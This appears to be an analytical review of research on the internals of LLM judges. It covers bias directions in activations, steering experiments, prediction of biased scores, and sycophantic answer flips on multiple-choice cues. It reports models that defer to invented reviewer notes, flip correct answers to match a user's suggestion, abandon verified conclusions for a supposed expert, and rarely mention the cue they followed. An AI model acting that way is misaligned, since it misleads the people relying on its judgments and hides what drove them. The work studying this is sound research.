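Xu and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the score in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. Most of the detailed results are for Llama, including the MDS plot mentioned earlier, which shows layer 25. The clean activations in that plot form a tight cluster, the baseline cloud, which the paper calls the baseline manifold. Most of the biased activations lie outside it, whether the cue is favourable or unfavourable. The researchers saw no matching pattern when they coloured the points by score or by benchmark, and concluded that the separation reflects bias rather than scores or subject matter.

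The lack of a link with scores suggests that the plot mainly shows whether a cue is present. The plot includes reviewer disapproval, which lowers the score by 1.56 points on average, and scholarly vocabulary, which raises it by only 0.17. If distance from the cloud measured how much a cue distorts the score, answers with these two cues should lie at very different distances, but the paper describes no such difference.

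The paper is also inconsistent about PCA. The main text states that PCA gives the same picture as MDS, but then gives the result described earlier, in which the clean and biased activations stay mixed. An appendix shows a PCA plot with the biased activations outside a tight clean cluster, which the paper presents as confirmation that the cluster does not depend on the method. This discrepancy may be because the appendix plot contains only biased inputs whose scores changed substantially, as its description suggests, while the mixed result covers all biased inputs. If so, the groups separate in PCA only without the inputs on which the cue had little effect.

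Xu and colleagues infer from the mixed result that the cues do not simply move activations in a general "low-quality" direction. This does not follow, because a direction for quality might also lie outside the top principal components. A more direct test would compare the displacement caused by a cue with the displacement between a good answer and a genuinely worse answer to the same question. If the two pointed the same way, the judge would be representing the cue as a defect.

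### How the traces change with depth

Xu and colleagues also plotted the displacements. Those for the "carefully revised" note and the extremist note overlap at layer 5, but are clearly separate at layer 15 and more so at layer 25. Two unfavourable notes, reviewer disapproval and the extremist note, separate in the same way, so the separation doesn't only reflect whether a note is favourable. The first pair also separates this way in Qwen and Gemma.

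So the judges do not represent every cue as the same generic bias. But each note follows a fixed template, and different sentences would probably produce different activations whether or not they affect the score. Testing paraphrases of each note would help show whether the displacement reflects the note's meaning or its wording.

The next table shows results for the unfavourable cues across Llama's 32 layers. The second column gives the share of biased activations that are further from the clean average, by Mahalanobis distance, than 90% of clean activations. The fourth column measures how well LDA separates the groups.

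| Layer | Share beyond the 90% mark | AUROC of logistic regression | LDA separability | Cosine of the LDA and logistic regression directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 48% | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 62% | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 73% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 81% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 31 | 87% | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias signal becomes clearer in deeper layers. Three of the four measures rise steadily, but the AUROC of logistic regression peaks at layers 10 and 15 and is lowest at layer 31. Xu and colleagues suggest that traces of the cue's wording fade in the later layers and leave a cleaner representation of bias. Another possible explanation is that the late layers discard information about the cue that the judge does not need for its score. The AUROC figures alone are not enough to distinguish between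 these explanations.

The 87% in the second column should also be compared with the share of held-out clean answers beyond the mark. That share could be well above 10%, the share of clean activations that lie beyond the mark by definition. The mark depends on a covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions, estimated from at most 4,500 clean answers. Without strong regularisation, such an estimate fits those answers too closely, so new clean answers would also look unusually distant.

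### Selection in the fitting set

Xu and colleagues estimated their bias directions only from pairs whose scores had moved by at least two points. For the boundary methods (LDA, logistic regression and the SVM), they also used only biased activations beyond the 90% mark. These methods were therefore certain to find some separation, so that separation is not independent evidence that baseline answers form a cloud with biased answers outside it.

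The distance filter also makes layers hard to compare. The researchers reapplied it at each layer, so LDA has to separate a different set of points at layer 5 than at layer 31.

They defend the score filter by arguing that a cue that leaves the score unchanged has caused no scoring failure, so a bias direction has nothing to explain. The filter is a reasonable way to look for a cue's effect, but a method that compares the selected inputs with clean ones can still succeed by detecting only that a cue is present. Comparing biased inputs whose scores fell with biased inputs whose scores did not would rule this out.

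The score filter also probably selected answers with higher clean scores than average, because an answer with a clean score of 2 cannot lose the required two points on a scale that starts at 1. Subtracting each answer's own clean activation largely controls for this. But the boundary methods compare the selected answers with clean answers in general, so their directions may partly reflect how good the answers were to begin with.

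The filter matters most for cues that rarely change the score. The irritated tone lowers Llama's average score by only 0.07, so the pairs in which the score dropped by two points or more must be unusual. A direction fitted to these exceptions may not reflect how Llama normally processes an irritated tone.

### Agreement, dimensions and size

The last column of the table shows that the LDA and logistic regression directions agree more in deeper layers, up to a cosine of 0.94. Because the two methods have different objectives, Xu and colleagues treat this agreement as important evidence of a low-dimensional bias subspace. However, both methods separate the same two sets of points, and under the conditions described earlier (normal distributions with equal covariance and plenty of data) they give nearly the same direction whatever the dimension of the underlying effect. Agreement may be low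 at layer 5 only because far fewer biased activations pass the distance filter there, which makes the estimates noisier.

Comparing the boundary methods with the methods that summarise displacements is a stricter test of agreement, and the cosines between their directions are only 0.55 to 0.65. These values are far above chance and compatible with a common underlying shift, but they do not show that the methods have found the same direction. The paper's main text describes the two types of method as converging on a common axis, while an appendix suggests that they capture distinct notions of a bias direction.

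The mean displacement and the top principal component have a cosine of 0.94. This is better evidence of a shared pattern, because it suggests that the selected pairs differ mostly in how far they move along a common line.

For the five cue types that Xu and colleagues analysed at layer 25, one component explains 39% to 47% of the variance in the displacement caused by the cues, three explain 71% to 79%, and five explain 83% to 89%. They describe the bias subspace as having three to five dimensions, although three would leave more than a fifth of the variance unexplained. Five is few in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but ordinary activations may be similarly concentrated, since the leading components of the raw activations explain over 80% of their variance. The paper does not measure how concentrated the displacements from harmless edits are, so it is unclear whether the cues are special in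 this respect.

Xu and colleagues found that clean and biased activations have nearly the same average length, with a gap below 2% at every layer except the last, where it is 3.5%. They conclude from this that bias changes only the direction in which activations move and not how far they move. This does not follow, because activations of equal length can be separated by small, large or highly variable displacements. The points (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−3, −4) all have length 5, but the first is 1.4 away from the second and 10 away from the third. Measuring the size of the shift requires computing the length of the displacement, ‖dᵢ‖, for each pair.

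### Similar directions in different models

Llama, Qwen and Gemma have activations of different lengths (4,096, 5,120 and 3,840 numbers), so their bias directions must be mapped into a common space before cosine similarity can be computed between them. Xu and colleagues first projected each model's activations onto 1,024 random dimensions. They then rotated the three sets to align the clean activations for 500 shared questions as closely as possible, and applied the same mapping to the logistic regression directions from layer 25.

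The cosines between the models' bias directions were 0.55 to 0.62 for the "carefully revised" note, 0.51 to 0.58 for reviewer disapproval and 0.47 to 0.51 for missing citations. Random vectors in this space have an average cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The researchers fitted the rotation only to clean answers, so they did not build in the match between bias directions. They describe the match as partial transfer and expect a direction from one model to work less well in another.

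Random vectors are an easy baseline to beat, though. All three models read the same notes, and directions for any conspicuous property of the text, such as a bracketed remark at the end, might align just as well. It would be useful to compare different cues in different models, such as reviewer disapproval in Llama and missing citations in Qwen. If those cosines were also around 0.5, the models would share a representation of appended criticism in general rather than one for each type of bias.

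### Would any note do the same?

Xu and colleagues report no control with a neutral note, such as the date the answer was saved, so their data cannot separate the effect of a note's content from the effect of adding any note.

A review note expressing disapproval lowered Llama's score by 1.56 points, but one expressing approval also lowered it, by 0.46. If approval and disapproval had equal and opposite effects, the presence of a review note would lower the score by about 1 point, and its content would raise or lower it by 0.55. Perhaps the presence of a note lowers the score because a claim about reviewers is out of place in an answer. However, notes do not seem to carry a fixed penalty. The same calculation for the two refinement notes gives a gain of 0.10 for presence and an effect of 0.67 in either direction for content.

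Other studies of judges' verdicts include a control of this kind. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) examines AI judges of edited images and compares most of its cues with a sham cue. Notes about a favourable majority raised the ratings for following instructions by 0.24 to 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, relative to the sham cue. The opposite happened with Llama, although the models and the task also differ.

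A control can also show that an apparent effect isn't due to the cue being tested. Lukassen and colleagues added notes that gave AI assistants identities such as "refugee", with "software engineer" as the neutral version. They tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. At the median, identity notes changed 3 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, and the neutral note changed 4. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that irrelevant placebo labels alone shifted the verdicts of several small judges.

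Content clearly matters in some cases. When Brown and colleagues varied their note, naming a source without asserting anything had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length. Stating a belief had a much larger effect, especially if the belief sounded certain and came from a domain expert.

Without that control, the activation results could have a simple alternative explanation. Several of the cues put a bracketed note at the end of the answer, shortly before the token whose activation the researchers record. These activations may fall outside the baseline cloud partly because the answers end in a bracketed note. The note cannot be the whole explanation if the answers in scholarly vocabulary also fall outside the cloud, because they contain no note. But rewriting those answers changed words throughout the text, which could itself move the activation. A plain paraphrase would control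 for this.

### Whether the cues are really irrelevant

Someone who learns that only 19% of reviewers liked an answer has some reason to doubt it, unless they know that the number is invented. Nothing in the judges' input indicated that it was. If the input really did leave out the question too, it contained little else that could help assess an answer such as the one about the forest, whose correctness depends on the options. Lowering the score somewhat could then be a sensible response to the reviewer figure. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) makes a useful distinction between reference information, which may help establish whether an answer is correct, and social cues, which can influence a judge without being reliable evidence of quality. A review note from an unknown source is hard to assign to either category.

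Xu and colleagues give two replies. The first is that earlier research on AI judges treats such notes as bias cues, and following this convention keeps results comparable. That is a good reason to use the cues, but it does not show that a judge should ignore them.

The second reply is a set of experiments with people. Six graduate students in computer science compared 250 clean answers with their verbosity versions and another 250 with their sentiment versions. Three graduate students rated 250 pairs for each of the bandwagon, authority, refinement and diversity cues. The raters scored the changed answer against the original for factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 3 (equivalent) to 5 (much better). Neither experiment included prestige.

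All the average ratings were between 2.94 and 3.04. Xu and colleagues used equivalence tests, because failing to find a difference would not show that there is none. These tests check whether the data rule out a true average that differs from 3 by at least a chosen margin, here 0.30, in either direction. The data ruled this out for every cue and every question. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judges' lower scores are an overreaction to the notes and not a rational use of evidence.

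This is fairly convincing for the rewritten answers, because the raters could see whether the new wording had made the text worse. It is less convincing for the notes. The raters saw both versions and could tell that the answer was the same, so "equivalent" was almost the only sensible rating, whereas a judge sees one version and has to estimate how good it is. The closest human equivalent would be to show each person a single version, with or without the note, and ask for a score from 1 to 10. People might well give lower scores to answers that a note said most reviewers had disliked.

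The published averages for the note cues also do not separate favourable from unfavourable versions. If the raters saw both, opposite reactions could cancel out. The people who took part could also judge the answers at least partly for themselves. Reviewers' opinions are most useful to a rater who can't do this, which may be true of a small model rating an answer to a graduate-level science question.

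Citations, a favourable cue, added almost nothing to Llama's scores, but a language model had supplied them, and a judge may be right to give no credit for a citation it cannot verify. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models were less likely to choose answers with invented citations. The median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had the citation, and fell to 41% when the better one did. They point out that some of the citations were implausible, and that only a test with real ones could show whether this reaction is a mistake.

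Brown and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's deference to a note depends partly on whether the note is true. Their note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so it was true only when that verdict was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up 18% of its correct verdicts and 30% of its incorrect ones. Across the judges and tasks the researchers classified, about a third of the corrections came from a check that the judge had skipped the first time. However, in 67% of the cases where the note led Sonnet to a wrong verdict, Sonnet had investigated and reached the right conclusion, then abandoned it to agree with the supposed expert.

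A displacement caused by a review note may therefore combine reasonable doubt about the answer with excessive deference to the reviewers. Xu and colleagues' directions do not separate the two, because in every pair they kept for unfavourable cues, the score had fallen by at least two points, whether or not a smaller drop would have been justified.

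## Steering AI judges and predicting their biased scores

A bias direction shows how a cue moves a judge's activations, but this movement may not affect the score, which the cue could change separately. Suppose an activation has two entries, x and y, and the later layers compute the score as 6 − y. A cue moves the activation from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the score falls from 6 to 5. If both entries are equally noisy, x distinguishes clean from biased inputs better than y does, yet x has no effect on the score. Distances and directions alone would not reveal this, but a researcher can find out by changing the entries one at a time. Adding 3 to x leaves the score at 6, while adding 1 to y lowers it to 5.

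Adding the whole displacement, (3, 1), also lowers the score to 5, although its larger component has no effect. So when steering along a direction changes the score, some part of that direction affects the output, but it may not be the part that makes the cue easy to detect.

### How strongly to steer

Xu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B one layer at a time, replacing h with h + αv as before, where v is now a bias direction of length 1. They used a positive α on clean inputs to test whether the direction can change the score when the text contains no cue, and a negative α on biased inputs to test whether removing some of the direction restores the original score. They estimated each direction in three ways: as the geometric median of the displacements, as their top principal component, and as the normal of a logistic regression boundary.

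Almost any vector will disrupt a model if it is long enough, so α had to meet two conditions. At least 93% of the outputs had to be valid scores, meaning whole numbers from 1 to 10. The steered scores also had to preserve the ranking of the answers at least as well as a change to the text did. For clean inputs, that change was adding the written cue. Preservation was measured with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

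Within these limits, they looked for the α that changed the scores most. A stronger push nearly always produced a larger change, fewer valid outputs and a lower rank correlation, so the best α was usually the largest one allowed. Their search doubled α until it broke a limit, narrowed the boundary by bisection, and then tried random values just below it. The chosen strengths ranged from 2.19 to 75.75. The results therefore show how far a direction can push the scores, which may be much further than a cue normally pushes them.

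The ranking limit is also looser than it sounds, because steering only had to keep the correlation with the clean scores at least as high as it was without steering. For the note about reviewer disapproval, that correlation was only 0.51 without steering. With the strongest steering for this cue, it was 0.58.

### Measuring the change with the Wasserstein distance

To compare two sets of scores, Xu and colleagues used the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the scores in one set to obtain the other. For whole-number scores from 1 to 10, it is

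W₁ = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(9) − G(9)|

where F(k) and G(k) are the shares of scores in each set that are at most k. If the sets are the same size, one can also sort both, pair the scores in order and average the gaps. For clean scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7 and steered scores of 3, 5, 6 and 6, the gaps are 2, 1, 0 and 1, so the distance is 1 point.

The averages in this example also differ by 1. The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the averages, but it can be larger. The scores 5 and 5 have the same average as 3 and 7, but the distance between the two sets is 2. The distance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. It also doesn't depend on which answer received which score. If an answer with a 4 and an answer with an 8 swapped scores, the distance would be zero, so a separate check on the ranking is useful.

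### Adding bias directions to clean answers

The table shows the distance from the clean scores with the written cue, the cue's own direction, other cues' directions and random directions. The last two columns are averages.

| Cue | Written cue | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer disapproval | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Extremist note | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
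| Missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Shortened text | 0.61 | 1.46 | not tested | 0.19 |
| "Raw AI output" note | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| "Carefully revised" note | 0.38 | 0.85 | not tested | 0.14 |

Adding the directions of the five unfavourable cues lowered the scores of clean answers, and adding the direction of the "carefully revised" note raised them. The reviewer disapproval direction lowered Llama's average score for the clean test answers by 3.43 points from 5.71, nearly three quarters of the maximum possible drop of 4.71. This is about twice the effect of the written note, so steering at this strength exaggerates the biased scoring, although Xu and colleagues describe it as reproducing that scoring. When they searched for more effective wordings of the cue, for example by changing the percentage of reviewers, the largest shift was 2.18 points.

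The table's Wasserstein distance of 0.38 for the "carefully revised" note on Llama looks wrong. The note raised Llama's average score by 0.77 points over all questions and by at least 0.41 on every benchmark, and the distance can't be smaller than these increases if the figures describe the same note and comparable answers. The note's true effect is probably close to that of its direction.

As a control, the researchers drew five random vectors per cue and used them at the same layer and strength. They describe the resulting shifts as an order of magnitude smaller than those from the bias directions, but the ratios run from 5.9 to 11.1, and only reviewer disapproval exceeds ten. Compared with the most effective of the five random vectors, the ratios are 3.4 to 7.0. The bias directions clearly shift scores more than random vectors do, but a random vector is an easy baseline to beat because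 it is nearly perpendicular to whatever direction controls the score.

Xu and colleagues point this out, so they also tested other cues' directions. Replacing the direction for reviewer disapproval with these shifted the scores by 1.38 points on average, which is 40% of the original direction's effect and more than four times a random direction's effect. They conclude that each cue's representation is partly shared with the others and partly its own. The row for missing citations is weaker evidence, because it compares other directions at layer 31 with a result from layer 30 that used a different estimation method.

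The shared part may be just a tendency to give low scores. All the unfavourable directions come from pairs with large score drops, so each probably contains something that lowers scores in general. The comparison with genuinely worse answers suggested earlier would also help test this. If a direction estimated from such answers lowered scores as much as another cue's direction did, a shared representation of bias would not be needed to explain the effect.

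### The effect of steering at the last layer

The six strongest results all come from layer 30 or 31, the last two layers. After layer 31, the model only rescales the activation and multiplies it by the output matrix, which gives a number for each possible next token. Adding a vector at layer 31 is therefore close to directly raising the probability of "2" and lowering that of "6". Success there is also hardly surprising, because the last layer's activation determines the score, so if the score fell, the displacement must include a change that lowers it.

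*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect strong effects in some layers. It predicts where steering will work by applying the output matrix to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. In one demonstration with two small models, steering changed answers from "London" to "Paris" at the layer this method recommended but had no effect at the middle layer. The layers where steering works well may therefore be those where the output matrix can already decode the concept, and not necessarily those where the model computes its answer.

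Xu and colleagues' results from earlier layers are more informative, although the shifts are smaller. At layer 15, adding the logistic regression direction for reviewer disapproval at a strength of 5.7 shifted scores by 1.74 points, close to the 1.66-point shift from the written note, and every output was a valid score. The change had to pass through sixteen more layers before it could affect the score. At layer 7, adding the geometric median direction at a strength of 5 shifted scores by 1.33 points. Xu and colleagues state that random directions did far less at every layer, but they give figures for random and swapped directions only at the strongest settings. Figures for the same controls at layers 7 and 15 would be more useful.

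### Subtracting the direction from biased answers

In the reverse test, the researchers took biased answers whose scores had fallen by at least two points and subtracted the bias direction. They measured success as the share of the gap that this removed:

1 − W₁(steered biased scores, clean scores) / W₁(biased scores, clean scores)

The best setting removed 61% of the gap for reviewer disapproval, 62% for missing citations, and 52% for the "raw AI output" note. If the disapproval note had lowered scores by three points, for example, about 1.2 points of that drop would remain.

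The researchers had estimated the directions from the same set of answers, so they repeated the test with five-fold cross-validation, testing each fifth of the answers with a direction estimated from the rest. The correction fell to 51% for reviewer disapproval, 54% for missing citations and 45% for the "raw AI output" note, so overfitting explains only a small part of the effect. A stricter ranking limit made more difference to the first two cues. When the rank correlation had to be at least 0.85, steering removed 38% of the gap for reviewer disapproval and 42% for missing citations.

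Steering could narrow the gap without undoing the cue's effect. Every answer in this test had lost at least two points, so anything that raises scores would bring them closer to the clean ones. Subtracting the same vector from clean activations would help check this. If the clean scores rose by as much, steering would be raising scores in general, which happens to offset the penalty.

Xu and colleagues compare steering with having a language model rewrite the biased answer neutrally, which removed only 9% to 15% of the gap. The 9% result, for reviewer disapproval, is puzzling because the prompt asked the model to remove the claim about reviewers and keep the answer, which should have produced something close to the clean input. Either the rewriting often failed or it changed the answers in other ways. Deleting the bracketed note would restore the clean input exactly, but the researchers leave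 out this comparison because a real user would not know which inputs contain a cue. However, their steering test also uses only inputs known to be biased. They present steering as a way to study the judge, not as a method for correcting scores.

### Sufficiency and normal use

These experiments support the claim that the bias directions are sufficient to change scores, because adding one changes the score even though the text contains no cue. They do not establish that these directions normally cause the lower score when the judge reads a note about reviewers. Xu and colleagues draw the same distinction.

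In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that steering in other tasks produced the right answers without recreating the internal state that normally leads to them. They gave a Llama model examples of English words with the wrong Spanish translations, such as "dog" with "gato", and steered it to translate a new word correctly. They also steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense after similarly scrambled examples. Steering worked in both, but the Llama vector was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations for scrambled and correct examples, and the Qwen vector was 77 times as long. Vectors scaled down to the length of that difference had little effect. Replacing the activation at the steered layer with the one from the correct examples had almost no effect.

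Shih and colleagues' results may not apply to judges, since they chose two settings in which steering was strong and did not study surface cues. But Xu and colleagues do not report how far a written note moves activations along the bias direction, so steering at a strength of 75.75 could move them about as far as a note does or many times farther.

A mediation test would use the natural size. It asks how much of a cue's effect passes through a particular part of the model. Let d be the displacement for one pair of inputs, so that v·d is how far the cue moved the activation along v. A researcher could then run the judge with each of these activations:

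- h(clean) + (v·d)v, which adds only the cue's movement along v
- h(biased) − (v·d)v, which removes only that movement

Suppose a note lowers the score from 6 to 4. If the first edit lowers it from 6 to 5.5, the movement along v is enough to produce a quarter of the effect. If the second edit raises the biased score from 4 to 5.5, the movement is needed for three quarters of the effect. These fractions can differ because the rest of the displacement may strengthen the movement's effect or substitute for it.

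*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) gives an example of such a difference. The study looked for the attention heads that vision-language models use to work out directional relations, such as whether one object is to the left of another. Disabling a limited set of heads could remove at least 90% of the measured effect. But keeping only a limited set active did not preserve the behaviour, which required nearly all the heads to be active.

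Path patching would show more precisely how a cue reaches the score. The researcher runs the judge on one input but replaces the signal from one component to another with the corresponding signal from a second input, holding the other routes fixed. This could show whether a particular attention head carries the figure "19%" from the note to the last token, and whether the score falls as a result. The tokens in the two inputs have to correspond, so a second input with a neutral note of the same length would work better than a clean input without a note.

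A simple direction may act through either a simple or a complicated route inside the model. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then edited that state inside the model. Cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect in one version of the task, but no single component accounted for more than 24% in the other.

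As a stronger test of what an edit means, this experiment also checked whether the models applied the next move to the new state. They did so 80% of the time in one version and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move also changed the result accordingly, so the edit had not just pushed the model towards a fixed answer. A similar test for a judge could add the direction for reviewer disapproval at a middle layer, then ask the judge what earlier reviewers thought of the answer. If the judge replied that they disliked it, the direction would carry some of the note's meaning. If only the score changed, the direction would look more like a push towards low numbers.

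### When steering is reliable

An average shift can also hide large differences between inputs. When Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on the 36 datasets mentioned earlier, the average effect was usually in the intended direction, but about a third of individual answers moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Two geometric properties predicted which datasets would be steerable. The first was how closely individual activation differences agreed with their mean. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the mean difference. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, because they pointed in different directions and partly cancelled out when averaged. The second property was how well the two groups separated along the line between their averages. The spread in the lengths of the individual differences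 did not distinguish steerable datasets from others.

Good separation along some other direction does not ensure that steering will work. Even in a dataset that was hard to steer, Braun could fully separate the two groups with linear discriminant analysis, partly because there were fewer activations (1,000) than dimensions (4,096). So a probe that detects a cue very well in a judge's activations may use a direction that is useless for steering the judge.

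Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested these predictors on six newer models, including all three whose activations Xu and colleagues studied. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio:

‖d̄‖² / (total variance of group 1 + total variance of group 2)

Here d̄ is the difference between the group averages, and a group's total variance is the sum of the variances of all the entries. Across 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect of steering. The agreement between individual differences and their mean predicted the effect nearly as well, but the number of dimensions the differences occupied predicted it poorly. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the ratio is only 2/8.5, or 0.24, although LDA separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.93.

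To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known feature direction. The ratio was high mainly when the difference of means pointed close to the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A low ratio may therefore mean the researcher has estimated the direction badly. But both this study and Braun's are correlational, so they don't prove that better separation causes better steering. Both also measure steering by its effect on multiple-choice options.

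For the judges, these findings suggest that fixed notes should be easier to steer than changes of tone. Every answer receives nearly the same note, so the displacements probably point in similar directions, whereas an irritated tone takes a different form in each answer. Xu and colleagues do not report steering results for the irritated tone or how many individual scores moved the wrong way. The rank correlation of 0.58 for reviewer disapproval implies that the same push affected different answers by quite different amounts.

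Successful steering does not identify a unique direction. Braun estimated directions from seven types of prompt, and for the same behaviour their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. No type was clearly better than the others, and datasets that were easy to steer with one were usually easy to steer with the rest. Similarly, two different estimates of a judge's bias direction could both lower its scores, even if the judge normally uses neither.

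### Predicting lowered scores

Xu and colleagues also used the bias directions to predict when a cue would lower a score by at least one point. Their simplest predictor projects an input's activation at each layer onto the LDA and logistic regression directions, then combines these projections with another logistic regression. A more flexible predictor uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It takes 24 features per layer, including the distance from the baseline cloud.

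Detecting a cue was easier than predicting a lowered score. On the full test set, which mixes familiar and new benchmarks, detection had an AUROC of 0.97, while the boosted trees had 0.84 for predicting lowered scores. Some of the information that reveals a cue therefore does not reveal its effect. The next table shows how the predictors of lowered scores did on new questions from the six training benchmarks and on the three held-out benchmarks.

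| Predictor of a lowered score | Familiar benchmarks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor using bias directions | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Boosted trees | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the answer | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The linear predictor was slightly worse than the trees on familiar benchmarks but much better on new ones, apparently because the trees had learned patterns specific to the training benchmarks. Which benchmarks were new made little difference. With five other sets of three new benchmarks, the linear predictor had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 and the trees 0.73 to 0.76.

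However, the test paired new questions with the same seven types of cue as the training data. These types differ greatly in how much they lower scores, with reviewer disapproval at one extreme and an irritated tone at the other. A predictor could therefore do well by recognising the type of cue and using the typical score drop for that type, without detecting how the judge will treat a particular answer. Reporting the AUROC separately for each cue type would remove this advantage, and leaving whole cue types out of training would show whether the predictor works for unfamiliar cues.

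The predictor may also perform well partly because it detects whether a cue is present. Xu and colleagues describe its task as detecting both that a cue is present and that it has moved the activation far enough, which suggests that the inputs with fair scores include clean ones. If half of them were clean, a probe that detected only the presence of a cue would have an AUROC of 0.75. Testing on biased inputs alone would better measure how well the predictor detects a cue's effect.

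The comparison with text is also uneven. GPT-4o-mini was asked whether an AI judge was likely to mark the answer down, but it wasn't trained on the judge's scores, whereas the activation predictors were trained on thousands of them. A text classifier trained on the same scores could easily learn that the phrase "19% of previous reviewers" predicts a lower score. So the results don't show that activations contain information about the outcome that the text lacks.

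The bias directions may not be essential to the prediction. On the full test set, the linear predictor that used them had an AUROC of 0.85, but logistic regression on ordinary principal components of the activations reached 0.84. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, the judge's own score. Computing the activations at all layers already takes almost all the computation needed to produce that score, and an answer that gets a 3 is more likely to have lost points than one that gets an 8.

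## Misleading cues in multiple-choice questions

Whether a judge should have ignored a note about an answer is often debatable. This is clearer for a cue in a multiple-choice question with a known answer, and researchers can compare cases where the cue changed the model's answer with cases where it didn't. Gupta and colleagues did this with seven types of cue and five families of open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Each family has a base model, trained only to predict text, and a tuned model, trained further to act as an assistant.

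### Seven cues for a wrong answer

The cues come from a benchmark that Chua, Rees and colleagues built to test a training method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). Three of the seven cues use few-shot examples, which are solved questions placed before the real one in the prompt. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest share of flipped answers among the tuned models, calculated from Gupta and colleagues' counts of flipped and resisted answers.

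| Cue | What the prompt contains | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | "I think the answer is" and a wrong option, in many paraphrases | 13–43% |
| Fake earlier answer | A wrong answer in the assistant's own previous turn | 28–99% |
| Irrelevant fact | A remark about one option, such as which letter of the alphabet it starts with | 7–63% |
| Wrong argument | Reasoning in support of a wrong option | 47–78% |
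| Wrong example | The same question, already solved incorrectly | 12–64% |
| Black squares | A black square beside the correct option in the examples, and beside a wrong one in the real question | 27–65% |
| Hindsight | Examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, then a bet that turned out the other way | 0–94% |

Gupta and colleagues describe a few of these cues differently. For instance, they say the example questions in the squares cue end with the word "squares". The table follows Chua and colleagues' descriptions because Gupta and colleagues took their prompts from the benchmark. The hindsight figures come from fewer than 100 questions per model, and no questions qualified for Gemma.

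Several prompts include a warning about the cue. The user who supplies the wrong argument says they don't know whether it is correct, and the prompt with the irrelevant fact includes a note that the fact may be irrelevant. This makes following the cue harder to defend than it was for the judges. Even when Chua and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reason step by step first, it still chose the cued option 14 to 67 percentage points more often with these seven cues than without them. In the sample of these responses that the researchers read, GPT-3.5 mentioned the cue at most 4% of the time for any type.

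Gupta and colleagues removed the reasoning step by telling the models to reply with a single letter. They measured the probabilities of the letters A to P at the last token of the prompt. Six of the cues use questions from the same four datasets, which cover academic subjects, everyday situations, logic and common misconceptions. The hindsight cue has its own dataset.

### What flipped and resisted answers have in common

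The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly without the cue, and collected its activations on the biased versions. For each cue and dataset, they then computed

d = (μ(flipped) − μ(resisted)) / ‖μ(flipped) − μ(resisted)‖

This is a difference of means, but both means come from biased inputs, so anything the cue adds to every activation, such as a record that the user made a suggestion, cancels out. The vector d covers all layers at once, so for Llama it has 32 × 4,096 entries (about 131,000).

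However, flipped and resisted inputs can differ in other ways, most obviously in the answer. At the last token, the model is about to write the cued letter for flipped inputs and the correct letter for resisted ones. If the cues pointed to C more often than to the other options, d might just mean "write C". Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with every letter equally common within each group. The average AUROC changed by at most 0.041 in any model, and the new directions had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with the original ones. A preference for particular letters is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

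A harder problem is how firmly the model held its answer before it saw the cue. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate this from the cue's influence with two quantities:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(cued option)

push = gap without the cue − gap with the cue

An answer can flip only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If a cue has a push of 3 on two questions with original gaps of 2 and 5, the first answer flips and the second does not, even though the cue influenced both equally. Yao and colleagues found that such cases are common. Within a model, the push of "I think the answer is X" varied by a factor of two or three at most between loosely and firmly held answers, while the gap varied much more, so whether an answer flipped depended mostly on the gap.

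So d may partly measure weak confidence in the original answer rather than the cue's influence. Running the same probe on the clean versions of the questions would help check this, since the probe should be able to detect a model's confidence there too. Gupta and colleagues report this control for the base models but not for the tuned ones.

### Testing the direction on new datasets

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a direction holds beyond the questions used to find it by leaving out one dataset at a time. For each cue, they averaged the directions from the other three datasets, projected the held-out dataset's activations onto that average, and computed how well the projection separated flipped answers from resisted ones.

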